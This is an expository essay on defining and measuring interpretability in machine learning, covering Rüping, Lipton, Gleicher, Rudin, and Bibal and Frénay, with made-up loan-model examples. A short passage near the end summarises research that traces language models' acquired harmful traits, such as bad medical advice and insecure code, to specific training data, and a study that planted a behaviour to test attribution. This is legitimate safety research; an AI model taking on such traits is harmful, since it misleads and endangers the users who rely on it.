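minimise *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*), with *f*<sub>G</sub> in *H*<sub>G</sub> and every *C*<sub>i</sub> in *H*<sub>P</sub>.

Here *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) is the probability that the full model gets a new case wrong. In the second problem, the user also chooses a measure of complexity, *comp*, and an error limit, *ε*. The algorithm looks for the simplest global model that keeps the full model's error below the limit:

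minimise *comp*(*f*<sub>G</sub>), with *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) < *ε*.

The limits on the regions apply in both problems, but *comp* measures only the global model, even though people also have to read the region descriptions. A three-leaf tree gets the same complexity score with one exception as with twenty, so the user has to control the number of exceptions through *k*.

Rüping acknowledges that the full model may be much more complex than a single accurate model. He also notes that the global model may contain only patterns that experts already know, while the local models contain the interesting cases. In that case, an expert who read only the global model would learn nothing new.

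### Four loan models

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of problem matters. Suppose 20 percent of the bank's borrowers default and the bank has four candidate trees, none with local models. The bank measures a tree's complexity by its number of leaves.

| Model | Leaves | Features used | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone repays" | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Small tree | 3 | 2 | 14% |
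| Medium tree | 9 | 5 | 11% |
| Large tree | 60 | 12 | 10% |

The bank will choose "everyone repays" if it looks only at size and the large tree if it looks only at error. The medium tree is the solution to Rüping's first problem when *H*<sub>G</sub> is limited to trees of at most ten leaves. Limiting the trees to seven features instead of ten leaves would give the same result. The small tree is the solution to the second problem when *ε* is 15 percent.

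The bank could also add a penalty for each leaf to the error rate, as GOSDT does with the training error. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the small tree has the lowest total, at 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. With a penalty of 0.001, the medium tree has the lowest total, at 0.119. The bank has to decide how many errors a leaf is worth under this method, and how many errors it can tolerate under the previous one, because the data can't determine either.

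The second problem doesn't always exclude the trivial model. If the bank sets *ε* at 25 percent, "everyone repays" is the simplest model that qualifies. It can also qualify under a strict limit if defaults are rare. When 2 percent of borrowers default, "everyone repays" is wrong 2 percent of the time and meets a limit of 5 percent, although it doesn't distinguish borrowers who default from those who repay. To exclude it, the bank would have to require a model to beat the constant prediction by some margin. But the constant prediction is sometimes the best one available, as it was for Quinlan's random data.

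### Worth understanding, or understood?

Rüping's argument shows that people shouldn't choose a model for its understandability alone, but it doesn't show that accuracy is part of understanding. The two can be separate criteria that both matter to the choice, just as a car buyer should consider both the price and whether the car has an engine.

Suppose the bank starts lending in another country, and the small tree's error rate rises from 14 to 35 percent. The tree hasn't changed, and the loan officers can still follow it and predict what it will do. If accuracy is part of interpretability, the tree has still become less interpretable. That would be an odd description, since the officers might discover the problem because they understand the tree. For instance, they could see that it relies on missed payments and find out that lenders in the new country don't record them.

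Rüping's definitions support keeping accuracy separate from interpretability. He points out that "rhinoceroses can fly" is easy to understand even though hardly anyone would believe it. For his thesis, he defines interpretability as using a set of models chosen by the user, or minimising a measure of complexity chosen by the user. This definition doesn't include accuracy, which is a separate condition that the model has to meet in his second optimisation problem.

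Sondhauss and Weihs have a better case if people want to understand the economy. An economist who reads a simple but inaccurate rule about recessions may understand the rule completely and still come away with false beliefs about recessions. Data fit is essential here because the rule is only a means of understanding something else. The regulator in the loan example, however, wants to know how the bank treats applicants, and so needs to understand the rule the bank really uses, even if it is a bad one.

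There is also a practical reason to measure the two separately. Rüping observes that people may find a model clearer when it agrees with what they already know, so it can be hard to tell whether they understand it or merely believe it. A combined score would make this harder. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, says that some evidence contradicts the basic assumptions of data mining, one of which is that good explanations are those that fit the data well.

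### Do the two fits conflict?

Many researchers believe that people generally have to give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model. If they are right, it matters in practice whether the definition of interpretability includes accuracy. Michie's example of the two kings and a rook fits this belief, since the more accurate trees were harder to read than the less accurate theories. Fürnkranz, who favours rules, also says that learned rules are sometimes less accurate and that researchers should try to close the gap.

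Rudin denies that there is any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) summarises the argument that interpretable models can perform about as well as black boxes when the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful. Developers can also find mistakes more easily in a transparent model, and fixing them may make it more accurate. The paper cites a 2023 comparison of models that predict reoffending, in which the interpretable ones did just as well.

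Rudin has another argument, which concerns the number of good models. For many datasets, a large number of different models have almost the same accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If *F* is the set of all the models under consideration and *f*\* is the most accurate of them, the Rashomon set for a tolerance *δ* is

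{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + *δ* }.

For the bank's four trees and a tolerance of one percentage point, the set contains the large tree and the medium tree. The bank can therefore replace 60 leaves with nine and lose almost no accuracy. Rudin argues that when the set is large, it often includes at least one interpretable model. This is plausible for loans, because much of what makes people default, such as a sudden illness, isn't in the bank's records, and no model can predict it, however complex. It is less plausible for a chess endgame, where the position completely determines the answer and models can keep getting more accurate as they become more complex.

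The argument is about what usually happens, so a particular problem may not have a simple and accurate model. Even if one exists, an algorithm has to find it. CART's tree for the Monk 2 data was larger and less accurate than GOSDT's, so anyone who had tried only CART would have overestimated how much accuracy they would lose by using a small tree.

Leo Breiman, who in 2001 took the name "Rashomon" from Kurosawa's film, believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He was interested in the Rashomon set for a different reason. Equally accurate models can differ in which variables matter, and that is a problem for Sondhauss and Weihs's economist. Two rules about recessions could both be easy to understand and equally reliable, yet imply that recessions depend on different things.

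The insurance model of Laub and colleagues is recent evidence for Rudin's side. It uses a separate small neural network for each fact about a customer, such as their age, and for each of some selected pairs of facts, then adds the networks' outputs. An actuary can therefore plot the exact effect of each fact. Laub and colleagues also limit the number of facts, keep the curves smooth, and can require that a curve only rise or only fall. In tests on synthetic and real insurance data, the model was more accurate in most cases than traditional actuarial methods and leading machine-learning methods.

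But someone who believes in a trade-off could cite the same results. The traditional methods include generalized linear models, which use a weighted sum of the facts and which actuaries widely consider interpretable. In most cases these simpler models were less accurate than the new one. Laub and colleagues say that people don't need to understand all of their model's parameters, as long as its causes and effects are transparent. By that standard, the insurer gave up no interpretability. Feng and Michie, however, wanted people to be able to evaluate a model in their heads, and nobody could do that with a collection of neural networks, even if they could read every graph.

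In a doctoral thesis, Bogdan Gulowaty reports a similar result for a method like Rüping's. The method turns a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, into a more transparent model with separate decision trees for different regions of the data. On datasets of moderate complexity, the new model performed about as well as the original forest.

Laub and colleagues describe the penalties in their training formula as a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. On the training records, this trade-off is unavoidable because the best model that meets a restriction can't fit them better than the best model overall. On new cases, the restriction may improve accuracy, because a less restricted algorithm is more able to fit chance patterns in the training records. Whether the bank loses accuracy by using an interpretable model therefore depends on its data, its search algorithm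 and the restrictions it chooses, and it can find out only by testing the alternatives on new loans.

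## Understanding a model versus understanding how it was learned

Rüping wants accuracy to count when people choose a model, but he doesn't think a person has to believe a model to understand it. His example is the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly". Anyone who knows the animal can work out some of the claim's consequences, for instance for aircraft safety, without believing it. Rüping adds that it is hard to see how somebody could have come up with such a claim.

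The example shows that knowing what a model means is different from knowing whether it is true or how an algorithm derived it from data. For Rüping, understanding a model requires only the first. He borrows his criterion from formal logic, in which an interpretation links the symbols of an expression to the things they stand for. By this criterion, people understand a model if they can relate it to things in the world and reason about its implications. Loan officers understand the bank's tree if they know what counts as a missed payment and can work out what the tree implies for someone who has missed one, even if they don't know whether CART or GOSDT produced it.

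Rüping's wording is less clear than his example. He starts from a dictionary entry that defines understanding as grasping the meaning or the "reasonableness" of something. People can grasp the meaning of the rhinoceros sentence even though it isn't reasonable. Someone who cares about reasonableness will want to know what evidence supports a model and how the model came about.

### Data mining as a process

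Soon afterwards, Rüping writes that the important point about interpretability is "to view data mining as a process". He means a process in which people study the domain, prepare the data, run an algorithm, evaluate the model, report the results and perhaps put the model to use, often having to go back a step. This is a different kind of process from the one in the rhinoceros example, so the two points don't conflict. For example, a loan officer who reads the bank's tree might notice that it ignores whether an applicant has a guarantor. The bank could then add guarantors to its records and train again.

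Rüping supports this with the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm can do better than chance on a particular problem only if the representation of the data suits that problem. Choosing a suitable representation takes a domain expert, who can judge the algorithm's results only if those results are readable.

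The process requires the officer to understand the tree and gives them a chance to change it, but what they understand is still the tree. Similarly, people need to understand a contract while they negotiate it, but someone who missed the negotiations can still read the contract.

Rüping's remarks about surveys fit this reading. He warns that an expert who took part in a project may be a biased judge of the model, because their opinion may reflect the experience of working with the data miners more than the quality of the result. If interpretability were a property of the whole process, that opinion would be good evidence, not biased.

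Knowing an algorithm can still help a reader. Rüping notes that people with long experience of one method learn its weaknesses, such as sensitivity to extreme values, and can spot odd results that a newcomer would accept.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton counts knowledge of the learning algorithm as a separate kind of transparency. A model is simulatable, in the strictest sense, if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once", and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". Algorithmic transparency applies "at the level of the learning algorithm itself", and Lipton explains it with an example instead of a formal test.

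The example is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One common way to train such a model is to choose the weights *w* that minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *w* · *x*<sub>i</sub>)² + *λ* Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>².

The first sum adds up the squared errors over the training records, where *x*<sub>i</sub> holds the features of record *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> its label. The second penalises large weights, and the positive number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The total, plotted against the weights, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so a properly run downhill search always ends at the same weights. This holds for any set of records, including records not yet collected. Lipton says such a guarantee may give people some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself on new data.

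Deep neural networks had no such guarantee in 2016, and Lipton wrote that researchers didn't understand how the training methods worked. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of training, called learning mechanics, which could help explain how and why a network's internal mechanisms form.

Even when an algorithm finds the one best set of weights for a model, those weights aren't necessarily meaningful. Lipton points out that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, a model without those features may associate vaccination with flu. A reader could draw opposite conclusions from the two models, although each has the best weights for its features.

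Lipton had also doubted that most people want this kind of transparency. In his 2015 KDnuggets blog post *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, he described it as the ability to reason about how an algorithm chose one model from a family of models. He observed that demands for interpretability usually come from outside the machine-learning community, and that end users more commonly want to know what happens "at the model level, not the algorithm level".

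Two later reviews kept Lipton's term "algorithmic transparency" but used it for how a finished model makes a prediction, rather than how an algorithm produces the model. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means that people understand the steps the model takes to reach an answer. The review's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the stored case most similar to a new one and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires that people can scrutinise the mathematical process from input to output.

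### Gleicher's framework

In *A Framework for Considering Comprehensibility in Modeling*, the data visualisation researcher Michael Gleicher (2016) defines comprehensibility in modeling as "the ability of stakeholders to understand relevant aspects of the modeling process", which includes much more than the algorithm. His framework consists of five questions: who is trying to comprehend, why, where in the process, how others can help them, and how to measure their comprehension.

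Gleicher's slides for a workshop talk, *Towards Comprehensible Modeling* (2016), list possible answers to some of these questions. The stakeholders are developers, data scientists, domain experts, the audience and the subjects. The process has ten phases, from identifying the problem and gathering data to acting on the results and disseminating them. The six reasons for wanting to comprehend include improving performance, building theory and building trust. Together these make 300 combinations, and Gleicher thinks one approach is unlikely to be best for all of them.

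Which aspects are "relevant" depends on the person and their purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down may need to understand only the finished rule, while a developer who has to repair the system may need to understand how a colleague cleaned the data. The definition can therefore be tested on a model only after someone has specified the person and the purpose. Gleicher's definition doesn't conflict with Rüping's, because it concerns the comprehensibility of modeling, and a finished model is only one part of that.

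### Two loan models

Suppose one bank scores applicants with a linear model that has 5,000 features. A program built each feature by combining hundreds of items from bank statements, and the features are numbered rather than named. The bank finds the weights by minimising the total above, so it can prove that its records lead to a single solution.

Another bank uses the short rule list about missed payments and debts. Like the earlier rule in credit jargon, this list came from a contractor's program that kept no log of its search.

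| Definition | Linear model with 5,000 constructed features | Short rule list from an opaque search |
|---|---|---|
| Rüping: people can relate it to the world and reason about it | No | Yes |
| Lipton: simulatability | No | Yes |
| Lipton: decomposability | No | Yes |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Yes | No |
| Later reviews: open path from input to output | Yes | Yes |
| Gleicher: stakeholders understand the relevant aspects | Yes for an engineer who only has to retrain it, no for an applicant | Yes for an applicant, no for an auditor of the search |

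*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), another review, claims that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The rule list is a counterexample because it is simulatable but not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

Such cases may be common, because short models are hard to find. Rüping cites a proof that even finding a decision tree within a constant factor of the smallest possible size is computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gets its simulatable models partly from elaborate searches, including GOSDT and symbolic regression, which looks for short mathematical expressions that fit the data. People who want a model they can work through by hand may have to accept that the search that produced it is too complex to follow that way.

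Suppose that GOSDT, which can prove that its result is the best one, returns exactly the same rule list as the contractor's program. If algorithmic transparency were a property of the list, one copy would be transparent and the other opaque, even though the two are identical. It makes more sense to attribute the difference to the searches that produced them.

The bank may still have good reasons to care about the search, but they concern whether to believe the list, not how to understand it. A program that tries millions of rules will find some that fit the training records by luck, so a regulator would want to know how many it tried and whether it ever used the test records.

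### Knowing when to rely on a model

The best argument for including the learning process in a definition of interpretability is that people can't judge when to rely on a model unless they know its data and training. Lipton recounts a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, who had in fact died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor could simulate this model perfectly and still do harm by using it to decide who needed care most urgently, because patients with asthma would then get less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

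In a more recent example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a published model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. No released file records which data trained it. The auditors had trained their own models on eight recorded episodes and left out two others. One of these models had an error of 0.075 on the eight episodes and 0.12 on the other two. The published model had almost the same error on both groups, 0.083 and 0.085, so the auditors couldn't tell whether it had learned from all ten episodes, only some or none. They therefore refused to call any measurement of the published model a test on new data.

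One can reply that both examples concern justification, not comprehension. The doctor must already know what the pneumonia model predicts about asthma to become suspicious. The auditors could measure what the simulator predicted, but could not tell how far to trust the measurements as a guide to new cases. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra, a prominent advocate of studying how models develop, similarly places a framework for understanding development within epistemology, "the study of what makes a belief justified".

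This reply works for facts about the search, but less well for facts about the data. In the pneumonia model, "risk of death" means the risk to patients who get the care such patients usually got. A doctor who takes it to mean the risk without treatment has misunderstood the model by Rüping's own criterion, since they have related it to the wrong thing in the world. The bank's records have a similar problem because they cover only people the bank chose to lend to. Readers therefore need to know what the labels and features measured, and in whom, to understand what a model's predictions mean, but they don't need to know how the algorithm searched.

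The argument also overstates how much people need to know before they can rely on a model. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes reliabilism, the view that doctors may use an opaque model once someone has established its reliability and clinical benefit, just as they may use a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. The robot auditors could apply this idea by recording new episodes after the simulator's release, since these couldn't have been in its training data. But new tests don't always reveal a flaw. If the same hospital tested the pneumonia model on new patients and treated them as before, patients with asthma would again do well and the model would pass.

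### Explaining a model through its training

Some researchers study training because they find finished neural networks too hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They attribute the difference to the world, which supplies most of the information in the weights and has too many peculiarities to compress. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well.

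Lillicrap and Kording conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them. This is compatible with Lipton's remark that researchers don't understand how deep learning's training methods work, because one can know what every line of code does without knowing why it produces a good network. Lillicrap and Kording also concede that they can't say how a trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They understand how to make the network, which helps them build others but doesn't explain what this one does.

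Saphra makes a stronger claim for the study of training. She told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that most researchers try to work out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Her example is an image classifier with neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented a network from developing these neurons during training, its performance improved, even though the neurons seem essential. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, reports a later explanation that the neurons are left over from early training.

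Whether cat neurons help a network classify cats is a question about what the finished network does, but here evidence from training corrected a mistaken answer. Still, in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra accepts that researchers can establish simple facts from a finished model alone, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property.

Other work treats development as the thing to explain. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" as well as why it gave a certain output, partly because an account of training can apply to every model that the training produces. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates a period in training when language models do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. The early model already copies the repeated name, which hurts its performance, but the computation that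 later suppresses this copying is still weak. Giving the early model the mature model's parameters for suppression moved its behaviour part of the way towards the mature state. Someone who looked only at the final model could describe how it does the task but would miss much of this sequence.

Training data attribution looks for the examples behind a behaviour. One standard method, the influence function, estimates how a measure of behaviour *φ* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more:

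influence(*z*) = −∇*φ*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the example, and its gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how that error varies with the model's parameters. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves around the current parameters, and −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*) is the estimated change in the parameters. Multiplying this by ∇*φ* gives the estimated change in behaviour.

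In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the behaviour in this formula with the activity of a direction inside the network that represents a concept such as "evil". They tested the method on language models that had picked up bad traits from further training on small datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half contained, for example, bad medical advice or insecure code. When they removed the most influential examples and retrained the model, it scored much lower for the trait. A model trained on only the most influential examples scored higher.

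This is good evidence that the examples caused the trait, and it gives developers a way to remove it. But Kowal and colleagues first had to find a direction in the network that represented the trait. Related methods also start with the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) locates an interpretable component and then looks for the training examples that shaped it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) distils a readable policy from a language model's refusals and studies how 200 training examples affect that policy. In these cases, researchers must partly understand what the model does before they can explain how it learned to do it.

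Biderman and colleagues distinguish attribution methods that estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again from those that estimate how each example affected one particular model. They criticize researchers for often confusing the two. An example's effect can change direction during training, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), so a single total may not show what the example did at each stage.

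An attribution may also look right for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model as it learned from rewards for its own attempts (reinforcement learning), then tested whether attribution methods could find the cause. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of the three training runs, this matched or beat the best method that used such information.

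## Bibal and Frénay's criticisms

Lipton and some later reviews used the same term, "algorithmic transparency", for two different things. Bibal and Frénay criticize this kind of confusion in their 2016 survey. They ask what interpretability is and how to measure it, and leave aside methods for making models more interpretable because they think measurement comes first.

### One problem, many words

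Bibal and Frénay sort the vocabulary into two levels. The first contains words they treat as names for a single problem: interpretability, comprehensibility, understandability, mental fit and "explanatory". The second contains interestingness, usability, acceptability and justifiability. These are separate problems, but measuring them requires measuring interpretability first.

Justifiability is the clearest case. A model is justifiable if an expert finds that it agrees with what people in the field already know. A credit expert has to understand the bank's tree to judge whether it is justifiable. But a model can be understandable without being justifiable. The induced soybean rule that required normal or lower rainfall was easy to read but contradicted the plant pathologists. Similarly, "everyone repays" is understandable but not interesting.

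Bibal and Frénay illustrate acceptability with an example from a 2014 position paper by Alex Freitas. Doctors may reject a decision tree with three nodes because they think it is too simple for a medical problem, even though they can read it easily. Freitas took the example from Elomaa's *In Defense of C4.5* (1994), which compared trees that make only one test with larger ones. A tree with one test and two leaves has three nodes, so the doctors' tree probably had only one test. Elomaa argued that such trees are slightly but significantly less accurate, which would give the doctors a good reason to be suspicious.

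In a similar case in Rüping's thesis, experts called short trees "unnatural" and said they did not "tell enough". Accuracy can't explain this complaint, because the trees were significantly more accurate than the experts. The complaint may not be only about acceptability, either. If the experts just wanted to classify cases, they understood the trees and didn't like them. But if they wanted to understand the subject, which was Breiman's second purpose for a classifier, a tree that left out most of what they knew may have given them too little to understand.

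The two-level scheme helps readers see that a paper on "comprehensibility" and one on "mental fit" may be about the same thing, but it has several problems. Bibal and Frénay write that an acceptable model has to be interpretable. However, Michie thought that users could tolerate a black box in some applications, and doctors who follow reliabilism would accept an opaque model that had performed well in trials. People can also check some kinds of justifiability without understanding the model. If a bank knows that higher debts never make a borrower safer, it can raise the debts in thousands of test applications and see whether any prediction improves. This works for a neural network as well as for a decision tree.

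The second-level terms are also hard to distinguish. In *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, a one-page summary of the survey, Bibal and Frénay (2016) reuse Freitas's example, this time to illustrate usability.

The first-level terms are also not synonyms for everyone the survey cites. Sondhauss and Weihs treated mental fit and data fit as the two halves of interpretability. Bibal and Frénay themselves report Rüping's view that interpretability involves accuracy and efficiency as well as understandability, so "interpretability" and "understandability" are not synonyms for him. The scheme therefore works better as a recommendation about how to use the words than as a description of how researchers had used them.

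### Counting parts or asking people

The second criticism concerns what researchers measure. Bibal and Frénay start from an existing classification that sorts evaluation methods by whether they assess a learning algorithm, an algorithm's settings, or a model. They add representations, and say that interpretability measures can apply to models or representations. They leave out algorithms, in line with Rüping's view that understanding a model is different from understanding how it was learned.

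According to Bibal and Frénay, researchers measure a model's interpretability with heuristics, such as the number of rules in a list or nodes in a tree. These heuristics work for comparing two models of the same type, but it is much harder to compare a tree with a support vector machine, which has no nodes.

A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only some of the training records, called support vectors, determine where that boundary lies. To classify a new case *x*, the machine calculates

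*f*(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *α*<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> *K*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*) + *b*

and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Each *x*<sub>i</sub> is a support vector, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label (1 or −1), *α*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The function *K*, called the kernel, often measures how similar two cases are. The machine in effect lets some old borrowers vote on a new one, and those who resemble the applicant most have the most influence.

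Suppose the bank's support vector machine has 400 support vectors and the bank's largest tree has 60 leaves. Both numbers describe size, but there is no reason to think a support vector is as hard to understand as a leaf, so the fact that 60 is less than 400 doesn't show that the tree is easier to understand.

Bibal and Frénay object to solving this by counting the bits needed to write each model down, an approach called minimum description length, because the count depends on how the model is encoded. If the bank stores the support vector machine's numbers to four digits instead of eight, the description shrinks by roughly half, but the predictions may not change. Rüping had similarly complained ten years earlier that most formal measures apply to only one class of models, and that those that apply more widely, such as the number of features a model uses, are very coarse. They are therefore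 little help in choosing between a tree and a support vector machine.

Backhaus and Seiffert (2013), in *Quantitative Measurements of model interpretability for the analysis of spectral data*, proposed measures to replace what they considered a more or less subjective judgement. Their data were spectra, which record the light from a sample at many different wavelengths. In a paper published the next year, Backhaus and Seiffert compared several types of classifier on three real datasets of this kind. As Bibal and Frénay describe the scoring, a model can earn one point for each of three abilities:

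- it selects features from the input;
- it provides typical examples of each class;
- its parameters directly encode information about the boundary between the classes.

Support vector machines scored one out of three, for the last ability. They store real cases, but support vectors tend to lie close to the boundary, so they are usually not typical of their class.

This scoring can compare models of different types, but Bibal and Frénay point out that it can't compare models of the same type. A decision tree would presumably get one point for selecting features and one for having thresholds that define the boundary, but none for typical cases, which it doesn't provide. The bank's tree with three leaves would get the same score as a tree with 1,024 leaves. Both would score lower than any model with all three abilities, even one whose typical cases each consisted of hundreds of numbers.

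The survey doesn't mention a further difficulty. Backhaus and Seiffert define interpretability as a model's ability to provide information about the data it was built on. This definition suits a chemist who wants to know which wavelengths distinguish two substances, but the chemist could get this information from a model without being able to follow how it classifies a sample. The three points therefore measure something other than understandability, although the survey uses them to answer the question of how to compare the understandability of different types of model.

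Heuristics also don't account for meaning. Freitas calls what they measure "syntactical interpretability", as opposed to semantic interpretability. The bank's rule about revolving utilisation and thin files has only two conditions, and a heuristic that counts conditions would give the same result if the rule used everyday words.

The alternative, a user-based measure, works for models of different types, as long as each has a form people can look at. The one disadvantage Bibal and Frénay see is that user studies don't quantify interpretability, so a learning algorithm can't optimise it the way it can minimise the number of leaves while building a tree.

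That claim is too strong, since statisticians can turn people's choices between pairs of models into scores, much as chess federations turn game results into ratings. The difficulty is that these scores cover only models people have already seen. A learning algorithm evaluates thousands of candidates, and people can't judge each one during the search.

### Can anyone compare models at all?

People see a model only through a representation of it. Bibal and Frénay remark that one could therefore argue that "there is no such thing as a comparison of models", only of representations. One could even say that people compare only visualisations, since a bad layout can make an otherwise readable tree unreadable. They offer this as a possible argument, not as their own conclusion. If it were correct, it would be meaningless to ask which model is more interpretable.

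Suppose the bank checks each application for five warning signs and predicts "defaults" if it finds at least three. Here are three ways to present this function:

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| Formula: add one point per sign, predict "defaults" at three or more | 5 terms and a threshold |
| Table with a row for each combination of signs | 32 rows |
| Decision tree | 20 leaves |

The tree needs 20 leaves because it can stop as soon as three signs are present or three are absent, which can happen in 20 ways, like the possible sequences of wins in a best-of-five match. All three forms give the same prediction for every applicant, but most loan officers would probably find the formula easiest. If a researcher showed them the tree and they did badly, it would be wrong to conclude that the model was hard to understand.

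Sometimes the tree is the better form. Bibal's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020), gives an example with two features and a boundary shaped like a staircase. Written as a formula, the function takes six lines and eleven comparisons, such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> is less than 5". The tree needs only five tests, because each test doesn't have to repeat the ones above it.

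These examples support the remark and also reveal a weakness in the survey's classification. Bibal and Frénay treat heuristics as measures of models and user studies as measures of representations. But "20 leaves" describes the tree, and the same function has no leaves when the bank writes it as a formula. Two trees of different sizes can also represent the same function. If both answers to a test lead to "repays", the bank can delete the test without changing any prediction. So a node count measures a representation, just as a user study does, and the two approaches differ instead in whether people take part.

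The remark goes too far, however, if it means that the models themselves do not differ. A counting argument proves that, in any notation, some functions have no short form. Suppose each application has 20 yes-or-no features. That allows 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different applications. A function can give either label to each of them, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about 10<sup>2,000</sup> texts of up to 1,000 symbols, so almost all the functions have no description that short. The argument doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so a new notation can only change which functions get the short descriptions.

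One could still give a complicated function a short name, but the reader would then have to learn what the name stands for. The chess master's named concepts made Shapiro's trees easier because players already had those concepts. This suggests a way to compare models after all. Let *R* be the set of representations that a certain group of readers can use. The complexity of a function *f* for that group is then

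*C*(*f*) = the size of the smallest representation of *f* in *R*.

If the loan officers can read only trees, the function with five warning signs has a complexity of 20 leaves. If they can also add up points, it is much simpler. Size is only a stand-in here, and one could use the readers' test scores instead. Both measures compare models for a particular group of readers.

One good representation is enough to show that people can understand a model, but a bad one doesn't show that they can't, because in practice nobody can try every representation. A trained neural network has learned real patterns and isn't a random function, so it might have a short description that nobody has found, but it might also have none.

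### Checking the gaps

Bibal and Frénay end with a list of gaps in the literature. The most important is that researchers had hardly begun to answer the question "do heuristics accurately model the understanding of users?" They add in their summary that researchers who use heuristics don't validate them on users, and that those who run user studies don't try to derive heuristics from the results.

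One of their sources, Rüping, describes a partial exception, a 1999 study by Katharina Morik and Martin Mühlenbrock of how children explain astronomical facts, such as where the sun goes at night. Developmental psychologists had recorded the children's explanations, which included the sun moving down to the ground and the earth revolving around the sun. Morik and Mühlenbrock wrote these explanations as logical rules. How often children gave each explanation was related to the formal complexity of its rule and to the number of formal revisions needed to get from one explanation to another. Rüping concludes that psychological research can justify formal measures of complexity.

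This is encouraging for heuristics, but it doesn't fill the gap, because how often children arrive at an explanation is different from how well an adult understands a model that a program has produced. The children may also have heard the simpler explanation more often.

Bibal and Frénay are less careful with Rüping's opinion of user studies. They quote his statement that a survey of human experts "is the most promising measure" to support what they call a new trend towards such studies. But by the end of the same paragraph, he concludes that surveys "are not practicable as a measure of interpretability". He argues that experts are hard to find and their time is expensive, so most surveys are too small to prove much, and that experts from different schools of thought may disagree. He adds that researchers have to devise a test of understanding, because some people will say they understand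 a model when they don't. Rüping then turns to formal measures as the more practical choice.

His objections mostly concern the opinions of scarce experts, so they don't rule out all user studies. A researcher can avoid several of these objections by recruiting students and testing what they can do. Some of the studies in the survey did this, recording how accurately and quickly people answered questions about a model. Others asked people which of two models they found more understandable, and the warning about people who only think they understand applies directly to those studies.

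Bibal and Frénay also say that researchers concentrate on "white boxes", such as trees and rules, and ignore "black boxes", such as support vector machines and neural networks. This is exaggerated as a claim about research in general, since Rüping has a whole chapter on making support vector machines interpretable, for example by summarising them with a short formula and a few prototypes, or by approximating them with logical rules. It is fairer as a claim about measurement, because most of the heuristics were for trees and rules.

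Bibal and Frénay want to replace the division between white-box and black-box models with a grey scale. They suggest that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree. This is plausible, because a support vector machine with a straight boundary reduces to a weighted sum of the features, and a sum of two features is easier for a person to learn than a tree with 1,024 leaves. To build the scale, they propose using the results of user studies to construct heuristics that an algorithm could then optimise.

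### Bibal's later work

By 2020, Bibal thought the field had settled on the word "interpretability", helped by a 2015 thesis by Been Kim and a series of workshops. He also separated it from explainability, which he defined as a model's capacity to be explained by external tools. One such tool, LIME, generates cases similar to the one in question, records the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions. The field agreed more on the word than on its meaning. Barbiero and colleagues still complained in 2025 that there was no agreed definition, so the survey's attempt to clarify the terminology had not produced one. The survey had a more direct effect at Namur, where Bibal based the first chapter of his thesis on it. Researchers at the university have continued with user studies and metrics for interpretability, according to HuMaLearn's *Our Research*.

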